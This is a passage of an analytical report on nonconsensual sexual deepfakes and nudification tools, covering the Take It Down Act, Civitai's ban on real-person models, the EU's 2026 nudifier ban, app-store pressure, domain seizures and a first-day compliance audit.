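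MrDeepFakes also seems to have been too small to account for the rise elsewhere. About 1,880 people posted there over its seven years, making fewer than 49,000 posts, or about 134 a week. If all of them had moved to Site A and kept up that pace, they would explain less than a fifth of the extra 737 posts a week. The roughly 2,600 extra newly active contributors on Site A also outnumber everyone who had ever posted on MrDeepFakes. However, MrDeepFakes' pace in 2025 may have been higher than its lifetime average, and some of its viewers may have started posting only after it closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe part of the change as net growth.

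These objections don't prove that the law failed to deter anyone. Suppose that better generators would have added 1,000 posts a week to Site A and that fear of prosecution prevented 263 of them. The gap would still be 737, and the law would seem to have had no effect or a harmful one. The study also counts posts, not views. MrDeepFakes had collected seven years of videos in one easy-to-find place, and its closure may have reduced their audience even if people kept making new ones.

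### Before and after enforcement

The data end in September 2025, almost eight months before the removal duty began. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence that any of the three sites was taking deepfakes down. Their study therefore measures how people reacted to the passage of a law and the closure of one site, when they had little reason to expect punishment.

Enforcement became more visible in May 2026, when federal prosecutors charged two men with publishing deepfakes of about 140 women between them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. The charges are unproven, but if both men had been posting since the day the president signed the Act, as prosecutors allege, a possible two-year sentence had not stopped them.

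In June the authorities seized web addresses under the Act for the first time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had reported the site, and French police arrested a man in Nice. By some measures the site was much larger than MrDeepFakes, with about 300,000 images, 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Nobody has yet published a study of what its users did next. Judging by the booter seizures, any measurable effect will probably be gone within a few months unless more seizures follow.

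4chan's request board had not shrunk by early 2026, according to a later count. *From Celebrities to Anyone* collected about 80,000 posts over 41 days from late January, or roughly 13,700 a week, compared with an average of about 10,300 during Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study. The two studies collected data differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The later count also predates the removal duty, though that duty may matter little on 4chan, where posts usually disappear within days.

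### Models of real people on Civitai

The Take It Down Act did not restrict the tools themselves, but Civitai, the largest collection of tools for imitating particular people, came under pressure at the same time. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the site by the end of 2024, with almost 15 million downloads. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) used a different label and found that about 15% of the site's 221,304 add-on files, or roughly 33,000, imitated particular individuals. Makers could produce one from as few as 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes.

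Hawkins and colleagues also labelled a sample of popular models by hand and found that 96% of those depicting real people depicted women. Not all of the women were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Civitai's rules at the time allowed models of real people but banned suggestive pictures of them on the site. A maker could comply by advertising a model with clothed pictures, and whoever downloaded it could still use it to make sexual ones. Hugging Face required the consent of anyone depicted, and models of real people made up about 4% of those Hawkins and colleagues examined there, compared with 18% on Civitai. The stricter rule may have contributed to the difference, but Civitai also attracts more people who make pictures as a hobby, and the researchers used different popularity cut-offs for the two sites.

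Civitai banned models of real people in the spring of 2025, in large part because of payment pressure. Its card processor withdrew in May despite the stricter rules, ending card payments on the site. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that Civitai then turned to cryptocurrency.

The same pressure would have had little effect on the people who made the models, because most earned almost nothing from their work. Hawkins and colleagues found that the celebrity models had earned about $1,500 in tips altogether, or around four cents per model. Nearly half of the 2,804 people who uploaded these models had uploaded only one, while a single user had uploaded 975.

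After the ban, users re-uploaded about 5,000 models to a rival site, or roughly 15% of the collection if it was still about as large as in December 2024. Those models probably accounted for a larger share of the collection's use, because people tend to re-upload the ones they like most.

### Counting copies across eight sites

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied more generally how image models stay available despite such bans. They searched eight model-sharing sites with 99 keywords, used GPT-5 to classify the descriptions, and found 23,947 models advertised for uses that at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts. Two human experts checked a sample of 500 and agreed with the classification in 90% of cases. The total covers models up to May 2026, with each version and copy counted separately.

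Three-quarters of the models are for sexual content, much of it involving cartoon or invented characters, and only 935 imitate real people. That figure can't be compared with the 34,439 from 2024, because the search used keywords from the sites' rules, such as "nudify" and "weapon", and could easily miss a model named only after an actress. The difference therefore doesn't reliably measure how well Civitai's ban worked.

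Wang and colleagues report that 41% of the models were mirrored, or copied from another site. Most of these copies are in a single archive, which exists to list models from elsewhere and publishes no rules on content. All 8,318 of its models count as mirrored, compared with about 9% of the models outside it. Even so, one archive that anyone can search may be all that users need.

The study also finds that 997 of the archive's 8,318 models (12%) were still available after a ban, meaning that they had disappeared from Civitai. They make up about 4% of all the models in the study. The 12% figure does not show what share of banned models survive, because Wang and colleagues do not give the number that Civitai removed. If Civitai had removed 2,000 models of this kind, about half would still be available in the archive, but if it had removed 20,000, only about one in twenty would be.

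They describe a mass migration from Civitai to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Nearly four-fifths of the models added to the archive that month arrived that day. But the number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The makers had not left, so this looks more like bulk copying by a few people who expected deletions. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the files behind the archive, and only 424 accounts had uploaded them, which supports this reading.

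A mainstream hosting company stores those files, and the archive mostly links to them. About 80% of the folders have no description or an empty one, so few users would know to report them. But the company could follow the archive's links and delete the files in bulk.

Wang and colleagues found two commercial services that run 3,930 of these models on their own servers, so customers can use them without downloading anything. Unlike the people who made the models, both services are identifiable companies that the law could reach.

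### Fakes of private people

A ban on models of particular people mainly protects people who have many photographs available and whose names others search for. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found 24,105 sexual deepfakes on 4chan's request board in early 2026, and about 56% depicted people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies of other sites had put the share of non-celebrities at about 5%, partly because sites such as MrDeepFakes excluded private people. But the add-on files shared on 4chan still overwhelmingly imitated famous women.

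Civitai's ban does not stop someone from making a fake nude of a classmate using a single photograph. The Take It Down Act covers the image only if someone publishes it or threatens to, and its requirement that platforms remove such images helps only after the victim has found and reported the image.

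## Bans on nudification apps and audits of compliance

The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish fake nudes but does not restrict the tools used to make them. The European Union banned those tools through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended its AI Act in July 2026. The ban has applied since 2 December. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat*, lawmakers added it because of the outcry over Grok. It is the most direct attempt so far to prohibit a kind of AI tool, but as of 5 December it had applied for only three days.

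### What the EU ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) bars anyone from marketing, putting into service or using AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for work such as criminal investigations.

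A supplier can break the ban in two ways. The first is to offer a tool intended for making such pictures, such as a site that advertises undressing. The second is to offer a general-purpose generator when such pictures are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get them without significant technical changes, and the safeguards are not reasonable and adequate.

The regulation's preamble lists safeguards such as cleaned training data, refusal training, output filters and abuse detection systems. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited images or make them sufficiently unlikely. This standard resembles negligence in Shavell's model, except that the required level of care should rise as other companies improve. A tester who got nudes from one chatbot in most attempts, while its rivals refused the same requests, would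 have good evidence against its maker.

Tools for making explicit pictures of real people with their consent remain lawful. Their suppliers need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture, and a box ticked by whoever uploads the photograph is not enough.

The ban covers only realistic pictures that show intimate parts or explicit activity, so it leaves out much of what happened on X. An edit that puts a woman in a bikini is usually outside it, as are many of the small changes that Fontana and colleagues found. Cole (2026) notes in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* that slightly altered pictures of well-known women in more revealing clothes were spreading on X in the summer of 2026. A seller could respond to the ban by offering edits that show women in underwear instead of nude, which would reduce the harm but not end it.

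The ban also does not cover most individual users. It applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses a nudifier on a photo of a classmate could be prosecuted only under national criminal law.

The ban applies less clearly to published models, because it covers AI systems and a bare file of model weights may not count as one. It is also unclear whether installing a hobbyist's add-on file counts as a "significant" technical modification. The Next Web reports that the research group AI Forensics audited small applications hosted on Hugging Face and found that only 3% checked their own output. The ban probably applies more easily to these applications than to the models underneath, because the applications have working interfaces. The European Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on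 draft guidelines that may settle some of the doubtful cases.

### Fines and operators abroad

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Under the AI Act, the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, so a nudifier with €1 million in yearly sales would risk at most €70,000. Even if regulators fined it that much every year, the firm could recover the money by raising the price of a €1 picture to about €1.08. The maximum fine would be serious for xAI or Google, but losing its web address, advertising or payment account would hurt an anonymous site much more than a fine.

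Responsibility for enforcement depends partly on who made the model. Under the rules reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office alone oversees suppliers whose system runs on their own general-purpose model, and AI built into very large platforms and search engines. Grok falls under the AI Office on both grounds. A typical nudifier runs on someone else's model, so national authorities are responsible for it. Some of these authorities are new. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only five months before the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

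The AI Act applies to suppliers who sell in the EU, wherever they are based (law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). European authorities therefore have the right to fine an operator in Belize, but they have no easy way to identify the operator or collect the money. Victims can complain to the authorities or sue, but they would face the same problem in court.

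The Commission has therefore started with intermediaries. On the first day it sent formal requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking what they do to keep nudifiers from spreading. It used the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms, because the ban binds those who supply or use the tools. The Commission's announcement mentions no request to web hosts or payment firms, although Cloudflare alone protects or delivers more than half of the nudifier sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied.

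Shultz, Heumann and colleagues object in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026) that the EU's strongest duties fall on the largest platforms, while most of the harm comes from small sites, often offshore. They want app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to be required to check their customers and to be liable if they fail to prevent abuse. As the model of the payment firm showed, such liability could also lead intermediaries to drop lawful adult businesses.

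### Britain and the American states

Britain has made it a crime to create such images as well as to share them. The Next Web reported in 2026 that Britain also planned to ban nudifiers by the end of the year. Data from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue provide a baseline for judging that ban. On 1 April 2026, 163 of the 181 nudifier sites in its sample were accessible from Britain, and only two of those checked that users were adults.

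| Place | Main test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Intended purpose, or foreseeable output with inadequate safeguards | Applies since 2 December |
| Britain | Ban on nudifiers | Planned for the end of 2026 |
| Minnesota | Owner of a site or app lets users nudify images, or does it for them | Passed in May, but xAI blocked it before it took effect |
| Tennessee | Technology designed for making unlawful sexual material | Enacted in 2025 |
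| Arkansas | Someone made a deepfake and the company lacked reasonable safeguards | Enacted in 2025, allows lawsuits by the attorney general |

The EU's two tests roughly combine those of Tennessee and Arkansas, except that the EU can act against weak safeguards before anyone has made a deepfake.

Minnesota's experience suggests that a broad ban can be easier to defeat than a narrow one. Its law covered general-purpose tools like Grok, which gave xAI a reason to defend its right to free speech in an American court, something anonymous nudifier operators are unlikely to do. A law limited to purpose-built nudifiers would probably meet less resistance, but it would not have covered the most widely used undressing tool of early 2026. The EU's lawmakers expected a similar objection. In the preamble, they accept that their ban restricts freedom of expression, and defend it as limited to realistic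 pictures of identifiable people who have not consented.

### The first-day audit

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an Indicator article, reports that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about one-sixth of their more than 38 million visits worldwide.

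Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. These may not have been exactly the ten most visited, because one of those was offline that morning. None of the ten sites rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began generating a nude version before asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's family of open-weight models. This is some of the first direct evidence of which models nudifiers run on.

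NewsIreland.EU reports almost identical figures from Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank that did the research for Green members of the European Parliament. Shultz holds a fellowship at Agora, so the figures almost certainly come from the same audit and are not independent confirmation.

The upload test is good evidence that the sites have weak safeguards. They relied mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings in which users confirm that they have consent. But the test can't prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the picture did not exist. The researchers used a fictional person because undressing a real one without consent would have been the abuse they were investigating. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how sites process uploads, or giving testers legal protection to use photographs that real people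 have donated. A test with donated photographs could only show that a site never asked the donor for consent, since the donor would have agreed to the test.

A check on the first day mostly shows whether operators had left in advance. Few had, although the regulation entered into force in July. The one missing site was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU. One closure is very little evidence that suppliers with ties to Europe leave first, as might be expected, and nobody has established why the site closed.

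The audit also provides no evidence about the effects of enforcement, because no authority could have completed a case by then. If a national authority asks the AI Office to take up a case, the office has up to four months just to say whether it will. The audit covered ten sites in two countries and did not measure whether customers could still pay or whether new visitors found the sites as easily as before.

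Traffic could provide a better test, because visits from outside the EU can serve as a comparison. Suppose that over the next year visits from elsewhere rise by 10%, while EU visits fall from 6.3 million a month to 4.2 million. Without the ban, EU visits would probably have risen to about 6.9 million, so the ban seems to have cut them by 39%. But visits by Europeans who use a VPN would be counted as coming from elsewhere. If they made a million of those monthly visits, the true cut would be only about 23%. An audit would also need to follow replacement sites, since customers of the original ten could have moved to them.

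Visits grew quickly before the ban. In October 2026 the ten most visited sites received nearly four times the traffic that Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* had counted at ten leading sites a year earlier, though the choice of sites could explain part of the increase. One site that the press often mentioned had more than doubled its traffic during 2025, to almost 2 million visits that October. With growth this fast, a simple before-and-after comparison would miss a modest effect of any law.

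### Prices, revenue and customers

Nudifiers usually sell monthly subscriptions or coins that customers exchange for pictures, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, July 2025) estimated that 85 sites together earned up to $36 million a year. This is an upper estimate, since the operators publish no accounts. It averages about $424,000 a site, although a few large sites probably earn most of the money. An average site would risk an EU fine of at most about $30,000.

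Free samples weaken some kinds of enforcement, such as cutting off card payments, because a person who wants one fake nude of one woman can often get it without paying. Blocking payments affects that person only indirectly, by taking away the paying customers who cover the cost of the free pictures. If revenue falls far enough, the operator has to stop giving samples or close, which would help but would not happen immediately.

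The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also describes a payment method that avoids card companies' checks. Some sites and most Telegram nudification bots accept Telegram Stars, a virtual currency that customers can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple and Google therefore process payments that may end up with nudifiers, even after removing the nudifiers' apps.

Customers reach the sites in several ways. The institute's figures for the ten largest are:

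| Source of visits | Share |
|---|---|
| Direct, such as a typed or saved address | 52.4% |
| Ordinary search results | 25.0% |
| Links from other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 2.7% |

Removing the sites from search results would directly affect a quarter of these visits. The full effect could be larger, because many people who go straight to a site must have searched for it at first. Removal would initially have little effect on regular customers, who could keep using a saved address until the operator lost that address.

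Websites that link to nudifiers deserve more attention than they get in the EU ban. Its wording does not clearly cover them, because they neither supply an AI system nor use one. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found that Google's first results included websites that review and promote nudifiers. Some operators pay these sites a commission for each customer they send. If enforcement closed a nudifier, a review site could send its readers to a competitor the same day, much as news stories sent some Germans to other pirate sites after kino.to closed. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover such "gateway" sites.

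Advertising brings few visits but may bring new customers. The institute found more than 600 identical nudifier advertisements aimed at British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. Meta had publicly committed to act against such advertising. On the first day of the EU ban, Mantzarlis still found Meta advertisements for the platform behind one of the sites.

### Enforcement through app stores

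San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in 2024. In July 2026 the city sent cease-and-desist letters to two distributors, Apple and Google, about 13 apps in their stores, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026). Like the state attorneys general's letters of 2025, these letters warned the companies but did not bind them.

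The letters came only weeks after the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had searched the same stores and found that its usual terms no longer brought up nudifiers, possibly because the remaining apps used other descriptions. In November 2025, Offlimits similarly found no store apps specifically aimed at making nudes. Soon afterwards, the Tech Transparency Project counted dozens of store apps that could undress a woman in a photograph. The results probably differ because Offlimits looked for apps intended for making nudes, while the Tech Transparency Project looked for any that could make them. An app store that removes only apps advertised as nudifiers will miss those that have the ability but are advertised as something else. The EU's rule on inadequate safeguards is therefore likely to matter more in the stores than its rule on intended purpose.

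Removing an app may not keep it away for long. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, an earlier study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that new versions quickly replaced removed tools and often used the old tool's name. A well-known name helps imitators because customers are already searching for it. Apple and Google would have to keep checking new apps, because a one-off purge mainly deprives sellers of the old app's reviews and ranking.

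### Seizures of sites that publish deepfakes

The two largest American seizures of 2026 targeted sites that published sexual deepfakes rather than sites that made them. In June, the Justice Department seized two web addresses where French investigators found 7,000 videos, as well as images, showing 14,000 people in all, TechSpot reports. On 14 September, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized 12 more addresses, where sellers had offered videos of about 1,200 people, most of them public figures (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026).

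Manhattan's prosecutors relied on a 2023 state law against explicit deepfakes. District Attorney Alvin Bragg said his office can act as long as a website is accessible from Manhattan, Cole reports. That theory would give the office jurisdiction over almost every public website in the world, including nudifiers if a suitable law covered them. It works for web addresses that an American company or registry controls, but operators can choose addresses managed elsewhere. The office says it will watch for the same sites returning under new names, which is sensible given how quickly seized booters came back.

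| Action | Target | What it did | Traffic before | Traffic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2024 | 16 websites | Made images | Varied by site | No comparable count |
| Justice Department, June 2026 | 2 web addresses | Published images | 4 million views a month | No published count |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | 13 store apps | Made images | No published count | No published count |
| Manhattan, September 2026 | 12 web addresses | Published and sold videos | No published count | No published count |
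| EU ban, December 2026 | All nudifiers sold in the EU | Make images | 6.3 million EU visits a month to ten sites | Too early |

Without traffic figures from before and after the seizures, nobody can say how many users moved elsewhere. A useful study would have to track visits to rival sites as well, because traffic to the seized addresses would fall to zero in every case.

Seizing a site that publishes fake nudes and closing a nudifier help different victims. A seizure removes an archive that strangers could search, which matters most to actresses and politicians whose names attract searches, but the tools that made the pictures keep working. Closing a nudifier doesn't remove existing pictures, but it could prevent new ones, including those that a pupil sends to classmates and never posts publicly.

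Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found manipulated sexual pictures of eight members, all women, on live sites. Another 22 members appeared on gateway sites, which placed a link to a nudifier beside the politician's biography or portrait. Such a page may contain no illegal picture while still encouraging visitors to make one.

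For 26 members, search results also still included pages from web addresses that had been removed or seized. Shultz and colleagues propose that search engines drop every result for a domain as soon as the authorities seize it. This would take little effort and would stop a closed site's old pages from advertising that such pictures exist.
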